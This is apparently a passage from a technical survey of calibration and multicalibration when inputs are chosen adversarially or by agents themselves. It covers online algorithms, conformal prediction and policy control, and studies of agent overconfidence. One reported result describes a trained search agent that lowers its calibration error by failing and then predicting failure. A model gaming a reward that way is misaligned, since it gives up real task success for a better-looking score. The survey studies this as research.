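An argument by the game theorist Sergiu Hart gives the standard rate. Suppose first that the opponent must announce its strategy in advance. The forecaster then knows the true probability of a right answer in each round and can state it, rounded to a multiple of 1/m. Rounding is necessary because a forecaster that stated a different value every round would have only one outcome for each value, and so nothing to average.

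Rounding introduces a bias of at most 1/m per round, or T/m in total. Chance adds noise. If the forecaster uses a value k times, the number of right answers typically differs from its expectation by about √k. In the worst case it uses all m values equally often, so k = T/m, and the noise adds up to

m · √(T/m) = √(mT).

The bias and the noise are equal when m = T^(1/3), as in the batch setting, and each is then T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the total error is about 10,000, an average of 1 percentage point per round. Over a thousand rounds, the average is 10 points. Even that is far below the fixed model's 90-point error in the court-case example, although these figures ignore constants.

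Real opponents don't announce their strategies, but by the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the order of moves doesn't matter if the players can randomise. So if the forecaster has a good reply to every announced strategy, it also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well without any announcement. The same reasoning works for any set of groups, because rounding the true probability gives small errors on every subsequence of rounds at once. The theorem doesn't give a way to compute the strategy.

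### An algorithm for many groups

Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, derive a practical algorithm that extends the idea of drawing between neighbouring values:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into n buckets, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For every group and bucket, keep one running total of outcome minus forecast and another with the opposite sign.
2. Give each total a weight proportional to exp(η · total), where η is a small constant. The largest errors get the most weight.
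3. When an input arrives, consider only the groups that contain it. For each bucket, add up the weights for forecasts that were too low and subtract the weights for forecasts that were too high. The result is the bucket's score.
4. If the lowest bucket's score is zero or negative, state 0%. If the highest bucket's score is zero or positive, state 100%. Otherwise, find two neighbouring buckets where the score changes from positive to negative, and draw between two close values on either side of their boundary, with probabilities that make the two scores cancel on average.
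5. Update the totals once the outcome is known.

Suppose past forecasts of 80–90% were much too high on legal questions and slightly too low on Spanish ones. When a legal question in Spanish arrives, the legal error outweighs the Spanish one in the score, which lowers the forecast.

Take the average error over all T rounds for each group and bucket, and let α be the largest of these. Lee and colleagues prove that its expected value is at most

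1/(rn) + 4 · √( ln(2 · number of groups · n) / T ),

where r is the number of grid steps within each bucket. The first term can be as small as the developer likes. With ten buckets, a thousand groups and a million rounds, the second term is 1.3 percentage points. A million groups would raise it only to 1.6.

As in the batch setting, the error within a group can be as large as α/γ, but γ is now the group's share of the rounds played instead of its share of an original distribution. If a selector concentrates on one group, that group's γ grows and its bound becomes tighter, whereas the same behaviour made the bound useless in the batch setting.

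The bound applies to each bucket separately, so errors in ten buckets could add up to 13 points. Converting it to the total error defined above gives an average error of about T^(−1/4). *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025) bounds the total directly and reaches T^(−1/3) times the square root of the log of the number of groups. Its method runs a separate learner for each group, while another algorithm gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.

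This method's running time is proportional to the number of groups. Ghuge and colleagues also give a version that calls an optimisation routine once per round instead of listing the groups, and its average error is about T^(−1/4). But it assumes either that the forecaster knows the possible inputs in advance or that the inputs are easy to tell apart, and a hostile selector need not meet either condition.

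Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* that many of these algorithms have the same two parts. One is a standard online learner that searches for the test on which the forecasts have been most wrong. The other chooses a distribution of forecasts that keeps the expected error on that test near or below zero, whatever the outcome. The total error is at most the learner's regret (how much worse it did than the best single test in hindsight) plus the second part's imprecision. Because the two parts are separate, developers can replace the learner when feedback is late or incomplete.

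### Multicalibration has a higher minimum error

Dagan and colleagues proved in 2025 that a forecaster can beat the T^(2/3) rate for plain calibration, although only by a tiny amount in the exponent. They also proved that no forecaster can do better than T^0.54389 against every opponent. When outcomes come from a fixed distribution, the total error is about √T, so an adaptive opponent makes plain calibration harder.

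A forecaster can improve on honest rounding by misstating probabilities on purpose. Suppose that, of the answers stated at 50% so far, five more than half have been right. The forecaster waits for inputs whose true probability is 40% and states 50% on fifty of them. On average, 20 of those answers are right instead of 25, which cancels the surplus.

In *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), Collina, Lu and colleagues proved that multicalibration can rule out any such gain. In their hard sequence, about T^(1/3) different inputs appear in rotation. Each input reveals its own true probability, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and the outcome is then a fair draw with that probability. The proof needs only three groups, defined by a small margin η of about T^(−1/3):

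- rounds where the forecast is at least η above the true probability
- rounds where it is at least η below
- rounds where it is within η of the truth

If the forecaster misstates the probability in a constant fraction of rounds, each one adds an expected error of at least η to one of the first two groups. Errors within either group have the same sign, so they can't cancel and they total about ηT = T^(2/3). In the example, the fifty misstated forecasts restore the balance at 50% overall, but they all fall in the group of overestimates and add five to its error.

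If the forecaster is nearly always honest, the error in the third group comes from chance. With a million rounds and a grid of 100 values, about 50 values lie in the middle half, and each appears 20,000 times. The number of right answers at each value differs from its expectation by about 54 on average, or roughly 2,700 in total over the 50 values. This total also grows as T^(2/3). The average error is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the constant in front of the rate can be small.

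#### Groups that depend only on the input

The three groups depend on the forecast as well as the input. If a developer instead requires calibration on a fixed number k of groups that depend only on the input, the forecaster can run a separate plain calibration algorithm for each of the at most 2^k membership patterns. The error then grows at the same rate as for plain calibration. This doesn't work for groups that depend on the forecast, because the forecaster would need the forecast before it could choose the algorithm to make it.

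But the advantage can disappear if the number of input-only groups grows with T, even as slowly as (log T)³. Collina, Lu and colleagues construct a family of about that many groups for which the total error is again at least T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. They build the groups from Walsh functions, which are patterns of +1 and −1 over the inputs. As in the hard case for batch learning, weighted combinations of the groups can separate low probabilities from high ones, so they detect overestimates and underestimates without using the forecast. The best rate is still unknown for families that grow with T but more slowly than (log T)³.

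The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Total error | Average at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration, fixed distribution | T^0.5 | 0.1 points |
| Plain calibration, adaptive opponent | between T^0.544 and just under T^0.667 | 0.2 to 1 point |
| Fixed number of input-only groups, adaptive opponent | same as plain calibration | 0.2 to 1 point |
| Three prediction-dependent groups | T^0.667 | 1 point |
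| About (log T)³ input-only groups | T^0.667 | 1 point |

The sequences behind the last two rows don't adapt to the forecaster, so an oblivious selector could send them, and the outcomes are drawn at random. An adaptive opponent can't force a rate worse than T^(2/3), because the algorithms achieve that rate against any opponent.

The exponent also matches the batch requirement of about ε⁻³ samples, because an average error of T^(−1/3) falls to ε after about ε⁻³ rounds. With many groups, then, adaptive selection doesn't change the exponent. But the online forecaster needs the outcome of every round, while a batch developer can stop collecting outcomes once the model is fitted.

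### Faster rates on easier sequences

Most selectors are much easier to handle than the worst case. A law firm may ask similar questions for months and then move to another field. Huang and colleagues' algorithm takes advantage of such stability without needing information about it in advance.

The algorithm starts with a single interval from 0 to 1 and forecasts its midpoint, 50%. It splits an interval of width w in two after using it about L/w² times, where L is one plus the logarithm of the number of rounds times the number of groups. By then, the rounding error from using a single midpoint has grown as large as the noise, so a finer grid is worthwhile. With a million rounds and a thousand groups, L is about 22, so the first split comes after about 22 rounds and each half splits after about 87 uses. If the true probability stays near 70%, the algorithm refines the grid only around 70%,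 and using fewer values means it accumulates less noise.

For plain calibration, the total error over T rounds is about √T if the true probability never changes and about √(JT) if it is constant within each of J stretches. A million rounds with ten stretches give an average error of about 0.3 points, compared with 1 point in the worst case. The advantage disappears at around 100 stretches, beyond which the T^(2/3) guarantee applies. With groups, the true probability can change every round without slowing the algorithm much, if the groups can represent how it depends on the input.

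A second paper by the same team, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), covers forecasts over n possible outcomes, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. In the worst case, the total error over T rounds grows as T^(n/(n+1)). With ten outcomes and a million rounds, the average error, summed across outcomes, is about 29 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

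The rate is much better if the true probabilities vary in only a few ways. Suppose a selector mixes k kinds of question and each kind has its own fixed distribution over outcomes. The selector may change the mix adversarially in every round, but the true distributions still lie in a space of at most k − 1 dimensions. If s is the dimension of that space, the total error is about

n^(1/(s+2)) · T^((s+1)/(s+2)).

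With two kinds of question, s is 1, and the average error in the example falls from 29 points to about 2. The algorithm doesn't need to be given s or to identify the kinds. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, again using a sequence whose outcome distributions and groups are fixed before play.

### Missing outcomes

All these guarantees assume the forecaster learns whether each answer was right. Users of a language model often don't report back, and when they do, it may be weeks later.

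Delayed outcomes are the easier problem. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a doctor who predicts whether patients have a disease but finds out only at a follow-up visit. They use a more lenient error measure, which takes the worst error over a class of tests instead of adding up the errors at every stated value. Over T rounds, the total error by this measure is about √T without delays and grows as √(T + D) with them, where D is the sum of all the delays. Over a million rounds, a delay of 100 rounds per outcome raises the average error from about 0.1 percentage points to 1, ignoring constants.

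Multicalibration is harder when the forecast determines whether the outcome is seen. A lender learns whether someone repays only if the predicted chance of repayment is high enough for a loan. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies a version of this problem for yes-or-no predictions, where the learner sees the outcome only after predicting yes. Farina and Perdomo give the first algorithm for multicalibration when outcomes are hidden in this way. In a small random fraction of rounds, the forecaster makes an exploratory forecast that always reveals the outcome, such as one high enough to trigger a loan. It learns only from these rounds and gives each one more weight to make up for the rounds it ignores.

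If the forecaster explores in a fraction γ of the T rounds, the exploratory forecasts add at most about γT to the error, and learning from fewer outcomes adds about √T/γ. The two are equal at γ = T^(−1/4), which gives a total error of about T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, the forecaster would explore about 3% of the time and have an average error of about 3 percentage points. In the exploratory rounds, it deliberately states a probability other than its best estimate, which may be unacceptable if somebody relies on the forecast.

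The proof also requires an exploratory forecast that always reveals the outcome, and outcomes that are settled before the forecast. The first condition fails if the selector decides what to reveal. Suppose a user reports only right answers. In one case, the model is right 50% of the time and the user reports every right answer. In another, it is right 90% of the time and the user reports five ninths of the right answers, chosen at random. In both cases, the forecaster receives a report in half of the rounds and nothing in the rest. It can't tell the cases apart, so its average confidence must be at least 20 percentage points off in one of them.

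Outcomes that go missing at random do less harm. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) covers this case for forecasts that give a set of possible answers instead of a probability. To protect against a selective user, a developer needs some outcomes from another source, such as a random sample of answers that staff check.

### A single decisive round

Online guarantees limit the total error across rounds but provide little assurance about any one round. Suppose a user asks 10,000 routine accounting questions, which the model answers with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy, and then asks one question whose answer decides a merger. The model can be 99% confident and wrong on that question without noticeably changing its calibration error.

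A separate group for high-stakes questions helps only if the forecaster has already learned the outcomes of many of them. With a hundred past outcomes, the forecaster could typically estimate its accuracy on them to within about 5 points. Even then, the selector could choose an unusual case within the group.

Longer attacks are easier to limit. Huang and colleagues' algorithm tracks errors from every possible starting round, so a recent run of bad forecasts soon shows up even after a long record of good ones. But no calibration method can protect a user who relies on the forecast only once and can't undo the result.

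### Passing the test without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's result implies that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass a calibration test on any sequence, so passing isn't evidence of expertise. *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (2016) gives the example of outcomes that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. A calibration method that ignores the inputs would predict 50% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting the next outcome.

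One remedy, which the same paper calls online recalibration, is to correct an existing model's forecasts so that they become calibrated without losing much accuracy. The predictive information still comes from the original model, and recalibration only adjusts the probabilities. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) extends this method to continuous quantities.

Multicalibration offers a more general answer, because a forecaster without knowledge has more trouble staying calibrated on a richer set of groups. If "odd rounds" and "even rounds" are groups, a constant forecast of 50% fails on both, and the forecaster has to learn the alternation. In the construction with Walsh functions, as in the hard case for batch learning, a forecaster with a small enough multicalibration error must be close to the true probability in most rounds. This holds because the input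 reveals the true probability and the groups can separate high probabilities from low ones. With cruder groups, a forecaster only has to learn the differences that show up in those groups.

Developers can also define groups by another forecaster's predictions. Lee and colleagues make one group for each probability a rival forecaster predicts, such as all the inputs for which it predicted 90%. A forecaster that is multicalibrated on these groups has nearly as low a squared error as the rival would have after correcting its calibration. Suppose the rival predicts 90% before every 1 in the alternating sequence and 10% before every 0. Its squared error is 0.01, and perfect calibration would reduce that to zero. The multicalibrated forecaster's error also approaches zero, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast.

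The bound worsens only slowly as the number of rivals grows, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. But it is loose even for one rival. In the alternating example, the proven limit on the squared error falls below 0.25 only after about 20 million rounds, although the algorithm would probably learn such a simple pattern much sooner.

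## Agents that choose their own inputs

An agent uses its predictions to choose its next input. For example, a protein-design program proposes the sequences its model scores highest, and the results influence its next choice. The inputs on which its confidence has to be accurate therefore depend on the data it has learned from and on any errors in what it learned.

The optimizer's curse leads the agent to overrated options even though it isn't trying to find its own mistakes. *Designing Cell-Type-Specific Promoter Sequences Using Conservative Model-Based Optimization*, a paper on DNA sequences that switch genes on, warns that optimizers can easily produce overrated designs by heavily mutating good training sequences. Its remedy is to train the model to give lower scores to unfamiliar designs that currently look promising.

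Selection by an agent can be easier to correct for than selection by a hostile user, because the agent's developer can often calculate the probability of each choice the agent might make and use those probabilities in the correction.

### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift. It has three steps:

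1. Training inputs come from an original distribution, and someone measures their outcomes.
2. These data determine a new distribution of inputs, for example through a model fitted to them.
3. The next input comes from the new distribution. The chance of each outcome given the input is the same as before.

In ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution doesn't depend on the training data. Here it does, through step 2.

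In their example, an engineer measures the fitness of some proteins, such as how brightly they glow, and fits a model to predict it. The engineer then draws a new sequence from a library with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted fitness). At λ = 0, every sequence is equally likely. At λ = 6, a sequence whose predicted fitness is 0.5 higher than another's is about 20 (e³) times as likely to be chosen.

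Suppose the model's errors over the whole library are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, and are independent of true fitness. The model is then unbiased on the library, but the exponential rule favours sequences whose fitness it overestimates. The average error on the chosen sequences is λ · 0.2², which grows in proportion to λ and equals 0.24 at λ = 6.

The engineer can't reliably correct this by reweighting the model's errors on its own training data. Suppose measurement noise makes one protein look brighter than it is. The fitted model then predicts high fitness for that protein and similar ones, so the engineer is more likely to choose them. The same noise also makes these predictions look accurate.

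One solution is sample splitting, which uses half of the data to fit the model and half to measure its errors. Once the model is fixed, the held-out data are independent of the choice of inputs, and the problem becomes ordinary covariate shift. But this leaves less data for fitting, and protein engineers may have only about a hundred measurements. The held-out data also stop being independent if they are used to train the next model.

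*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the definition to many rounds. In multistep feedback covariate shift, the distribution of each new input may depend on all earlier inputs and outcomes. This covers repeated rounds of protein design, as well as active learning, which uses a model to choose the measurements expected to be most informative.

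### Conformal prediction with known choice probabilities

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the engineer sets aside 99 measured proteins and records the size of the model's error on each. The interval for a new protein is the model's prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest of these errors. If the new protein comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

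This works for any model, although a poor model produces wide intervals. An interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the true value. The guarantee applies to average coverage over all inputs, so coverage may be lower for some kinds of protein.

When an agent chooses the new protein, the ranks are no longer equally likely. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the 99 held-out measurements, weights can correct for this:

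1. For each held-out protein, calculate the density ratio: the probability that the agent would choose it now, divided by its probability under the original distribution.
2. Calculate the same ratio for the new protein.
3. Divide all the ratios by their total, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Go through the held-out errors from smallest to largest, adding up their weights until the sum reaches 90%. Use the error at that point as the margin on each side of the prediction.

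The new protein's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large.

Suppose 90 of the 99 held-out proteins have errors below 0.1 and a density ratio of 0.5. The other nine have high predicted fitness, errors of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a density ratio of 6. The unweighted method gives a margin just below 0.1. But weighted by density ratio, the nine high-scoring proteins make up 54/99, or about 55%, of the agent's likely choices, so an interval with that margin would contain the truth only about 45% of the time.

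With weights, the ratios for a new high-scoring protein total 45 + 54 + 6 = 105, and 90% of that is 94.5. The 90 ordinary proteins and the first eight high-scoring ones contribute 45 + 48 = 93, so the sum passes 94.5 only at the ninth, and the margin is 0.9. The interval is much less informative, but it has the promised coverage.

If the new protein's own weight exceeds 10%, the interval is infinitely wide. With 99 held-out proteins whose density ratios average 1, this happens when the new protein's ratio is above 11. Rare selections are therefore a problem for this method too, but the user can at least see the problem from the infinite interval.

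#### When the same data train the model

Fannjiang and colleagues also derived weights for when the engineer uses all the data both to fit the model and to measure its errors. The method tests each possible fitness value y for the new protein. For each measured protein, it removes that protein from the data, adds the new one with fitness y, and refits the model. It then records the refitted model's error on the removed protein and the probability that an agent using this model would have chosen that protein. The method includes y in the set unless the new protein's error is too large compared with these weighted errors.

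With n measurements, this takes n + 1 fits for each value of y. For some models, including ridge regression, the predictions change linearly with y, so n + 1 fits are enough for all values of y.

Prinster and colleagues proved that valid weights exist for practically any data distribution, including those produced by many rounds of feedback. Each protein's weight is the probability that it was chosen last, given the measured proteins and the new one but not their order. This equals the total probability of the orderings in which that protein comes last, divided by the total probability of all orderings.

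The probability of an ordering combines the probability of choosing each input given the earlier data with the probability of each outcome given its input. The outcome probabilities are the same for every ordering, so they cancel. The calculation therefore requires the agent's choice probabilities, but not knowledge of how fitness depends on the protein's sequence.

The amount of computation grows quickly with each round. With 32 initial measurements, the exact weights in the fifth round involve about 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37, or 52 million, terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore proposed using only the choice probabilities from the last few rounds. Using only the last two reduces this to about 1,300 terms. The guarantee applies only to the exact weights, so the evidence for this shortcut is experimental.

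They tested it on a library of fluorescent proteins whose brightness other researchers had already measured. The agent started with 32 random proteins and chose one new protein in each of five rounds, with λ = 8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the two-round approximation kept coverage above the target in every round, for both red and blue fluorescence. The standard method's coverage fell below the target, as did the one-step method's in the second to fourth rounds.

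With a neural network as the model, approximations using three or four rounds maintained coverage for ten rounds, but some intervals were infinitely wide. In active learning, the three-round version maintained coverage over 70 rounds. The baselines did not, including an online method that widens its intervals after misses. All these experiments measured coverage on inputs that the agent had selected.

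### Limiting the agent's choices

Wide intervals mean that the agent has moved too far from its data. Prinster and colleagues found that limiting the agent's choice probabilities could keep the intervals finite without losing coverage. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a method for deciding how far an agent may depart from past behaviour.

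The method starts with a safe policy, a rule for choosing actions that is known to have an acceptable average loss. The loss might be 1 if a proposed protein can't be made and 0 otherwise. The developer also has an optimised policy that may perform better but is untested. The method combines the two by capping the optimised policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

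Suppose the safe policy chooses routine designs 90% of the time and novel ones 10%, while the optimised policy chooses routine designs 20% of the time and novel ones 80%. Routine designs fail 5% of the time and novel ones 30%, so the failure rate is 7.5% under the safe policy and 25% under the optimised one. At β = 2, the limit on novel designs is 2 × 10% = 20%. The optimised policy's 20% for routine designs is unchanged, so after rescaling each kind is half of the choices and the failure rate is 17.5%. If the developer tolerates a failure rate of 15%, the largest acceptable β is about 1.33, which allows 40% novel designs after rescaling.

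In practice, the developer doesn't know the failure rates, so the method estimates them by reweighting the outcomes of past actions. It also adds an allowance in case the new action has the worst possible loss. It starts with a small β, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises β until the estimated loss would exceed the tolerance α.

Choosing the most aggressive policy that looks safe introduces its own selection bias, because luck can make a policy look safer than it is. The guarantee accounts for this with an extra term:

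expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one past observation is replaced. If α is 0.2, B is 1 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.24.

Two of the main experiments let the agent choose its own inputs. In active learning on three datasets (a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use), the method kept the rate of constraint violations at the 20% target while the model's test error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the constraint.

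In the other experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem resembling protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. The method controlled this share. With tolerances above 60%, the search also did slightly better than with no control, probably because it wasted fewer trials. That improvement is encouraging, but most people wouldn't consider a 60% failure rate safe. The third main experiment filtered false claims from answers to a fixed set of medical questions, so it didn't test self-selection.

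#### Assumptions

The guarantee holds only if the safe policy really is safe and the developer can calculate the probability of each action under both policies. The policies must also overlap, so that neither takes actions that are impossible under the other. The distribution of situations the agent faces must stay the same, and so must the loss from a given action in a given situation. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average loss. Calculating the exact weights takes too much computation, so the experiments used an approximation that treats all past policies as a single mixture.

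An action's probability can be hard to calculate when the agent is a language model. The model assigns a probability to every word it writes, but an agent that reasons before acting can reach the same action through many chains of reasoning, and the action's probability is the sum over all of them. Users of a commercial model may not have access even to the word probabilities.

#### Comparison with multicalibration

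Conformal weighting corrects for one selector with known choice probabilities, while multicalibration prepares a model for a class of selectors without knowing which one will appear. Knowing the selector can greatly reduce the data needed. For a density ratio of 10, about 90 measurements are enough for a finite 90% interval. By the earlier calculation, 8 million samples would keep a multicalibrated model's bias below 5 points for all rules in a large class that select at least 10% of inputs. The comparison is rough, because the guarantees differ and an interval based on 90 measurements could be very wide.

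Conformal prediction and multicalibration also produce different outputs. Conformal sets are informative for quantities such as brightness, but for a task that either succeeds or fails, the only non-empty sets are "success", "failure" and both. A multicalibrated probability gives more detail. A developer who knows the rule an agent uses to choose its inputs can also add that rule to the group class as a weighting, but the rule may change whenever the agent learns something new.

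### How well calibrated are language-model agents?

In most studies of language-model agents, researchers choose the tasks. The agent chooses its actions within each task, such as which files to read, but not the task itself. These studies therefore don't directly show how accurate an agent's confidence would be if it chose its own tasks.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 randomly sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial software problems. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. It could read the code but not run it. The table shows the average estimates.

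| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After reviewing the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were overconfident by 34 to 55 points after reviewing the finished solution. Their confidence fell during the work, but by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so the decline is not good evidence that they were becoming aware of failure.

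The final estimates also separated successes from failures poorly. A randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, where 50% is chance. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better for all three models, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

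When Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, the success rate was only about 20%. If the same pattern held for tasks an agent chose for itself, an agent that accepted only tasks it was nearly certain about would fail about 80% of the time. Newer models have replaced all three, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, and simply rescaling its original estimates worked much better. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failures, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

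#### Search and code

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that it got wrong with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training to use a search engine. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 89% after training to run code.

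Xuan and colleagues think this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it supports the answer. The agent wrote its own search queries, so it partly selected the evidence that raised its confidence. But the questions were fixed, and the study didn't separate the effect of choosing the queries from that of seeing more text.

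They then trained search agents with a reward for both accuracy and calibration. On a separate set of factual questions, this reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.61 to 0.19 and raised its accuracy from 34.8% to 36.6%. Another version of the reward reduced ECE to 0.03, but accuracy fell to 21.2%. Under that version, a wrong answer with 0% confidence earned as much as a right answer with 0% confidence, so failing and predicting failure was a safe strategy. An agent can thus improve its calibration by making the outcomes it influences easier to predict.

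#### Evidence from the whole run

An agent's final statement of confidence leaves out much of what happened during its work. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used a simple logistic regression to estimate the probability of success from 48 features of the entire run, such as how the probabilities of the agent's words changed from step to step.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this reduced ECE from 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.03. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.10. The method was less successful at separating right answers from wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored a right answer above a wrong one 64% of the time, compared with 61% for stated confidence. Much of the ECE improvement on that benchmark probably came from learning that the agent usually fails. Both benchmarks use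 fixed questions. If an agent sought out easier or harder ones, the correction could become inaccurate.

#### Learning to predict failure

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, at every step, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. The agent carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The main tests used live runs, so the agent stated its confidence in situations that its own actions had produced. This is closer to self-selection than a test on recorded runs, although the researcher still supplied the tasks.

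Training reduced ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this reduction again came from learning the overall success rate. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

The agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but those attempts made up a much smaller share of its steps because failed attempts lasted longer. So even though the tasks were fixed, the agent's behaviour affected the mix of inputs used to measure its calibration.

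The agent also became somewhat better at distinguishing success from failure. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In a second simulation, TextWorld, it did get better at telling such attempts apart during the first few steps. Over all steps in ALFWorld, the highest confidence estimates, which an agent would use to select its next task, remained too high.

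### Selection noise in self-improvement loops

Some agents also select changes to themselves. A language model might rewrite its own instructions, test each version on a small set of questions, and keep the one that scores highest. That score also serves as the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, and it tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a model writes four equally good sets of instructions, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions. On a 16-question test, the highest-scoring set will typically score about 6 percentage points above the average of the four by chance alone. With 256 questions, the gap is about 1.4 points.

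Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a preregistered study of two Qwen models. The models repeatedly rewrote their instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking requests or solving arithmetic problems. Each round used the same test questions, and the researchers checked the final instructions on 600 others. With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

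The problem is worse when there is little left to improve. In an earlier set of runs, only 4–39% of rewrites after the first were better than the version they would replace. When a newer model started from competent instructions and used 16 test questions, the average reported gains were 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on banking requests, but the actual changes were −2.2 and 0.0 points.

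Keeping a lucky version can also make the loop reject real improvements, because later versions must beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this, but their experiments didn't isolate the cause.

The researchers tried stricter rules for accepting changes: significance tests, a rule that confirmed each winner on the other half of the test questions, and a statistical adjustment based on pilot runs. None led to better final accuracy than keeping any version with a higher score. Using more test questions improved final accuracy on question classification but not on arithmetic.

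Measuring the gain accurately was easier than increasing it. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 questions the loop never used for selection, which required about a tenth as much work as the loop's own 16-question evaluations. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too imprecise to detect a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred questions. The bias also returns if the loop starts using the separate questions to choose which version to keep.

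## Users who know more than the model, and predictions that change outcomes

The reweighting identity holds only if selection doesn't change the probability of each outcome given the model's input. This condition fails when a user chooses questions using information that the input doesn't contain. It also fails when people act on a stated probability and so change the outcome.

### Trap questions

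Suppose 1,000 legal questions look alike to a model, which assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 700 right. Some of the questions depend on a rule that a court changed last week, but their wording doesn't show it. A lawyer who keeps up with court rulings picks out 200 questions that the change probably affects and sends the model only those. The model gets 150 of them wrong, so its accuracy is 25% and its confidence is 45 percentage points too high. On the other 800 questions, its accuracy is 650/800, or about 81%.

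No group defined on the model's inputs can reveal this. Traps are equally common among long and short questions, English and Spanish ones, and any other subset that the wording could define. Apart from chance variation, the model is right on 70% of every such subset, so it is multicalibrated for every possible class of input groups. More data of the same kind would only confirm this. (A user who recognises traps from the wording alone has the same information as the model but computes more with it, which is a separate problem.)

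The size of the error depends on how closely the lawyer's suspicions track the model's mistakes. Write s = 1 for the questions she suspects, s = 0 for the rest, and γ for the share she sends. Then

accuracy on the questions sent − overall accuracy = Cov(s, y) / γ,

where Cov is the covariance. Here it equals 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.70) = −0.09, and dividing by 0.2 gives −0.45. The formula resembles the bound α/γ, but calibrating on input groups can't shrink the numerator, because it depends on what the lawyer knows. If she could identify every mistake, she could send 300 questions and get 300 wrong answers.

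### Testing for hidden knowledge

A developer who has a record of the user's judgements can measure this covariance. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) turned the idea into a test of whether experts have information that a class of models doesn't capture. They use multicalibration to divide the inputs into subsets within which every model in the class has a covariance of at most α with the outcome, then check whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome inside each subset.

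For models with yes-or-no outputs, they prove that the expert's covariance is at most √(α/2) if some model in the class can account for the expert's information. At α = 0.01, this limit is about 0.07. The lawyer's covariance is 0.09, so no model in the class can fully account for what she knows.

The test doesn't show whether the expert's advantage comes from extra information or from applying a better rule to the same information. In one experiment, eight algorithms all diagnosed a collapsed lung in the same 148 of 500 patients. Three radiologists cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this subset who didn't have the condition, though they also missed 7–27% of the real cases. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no hidden information about the patients.

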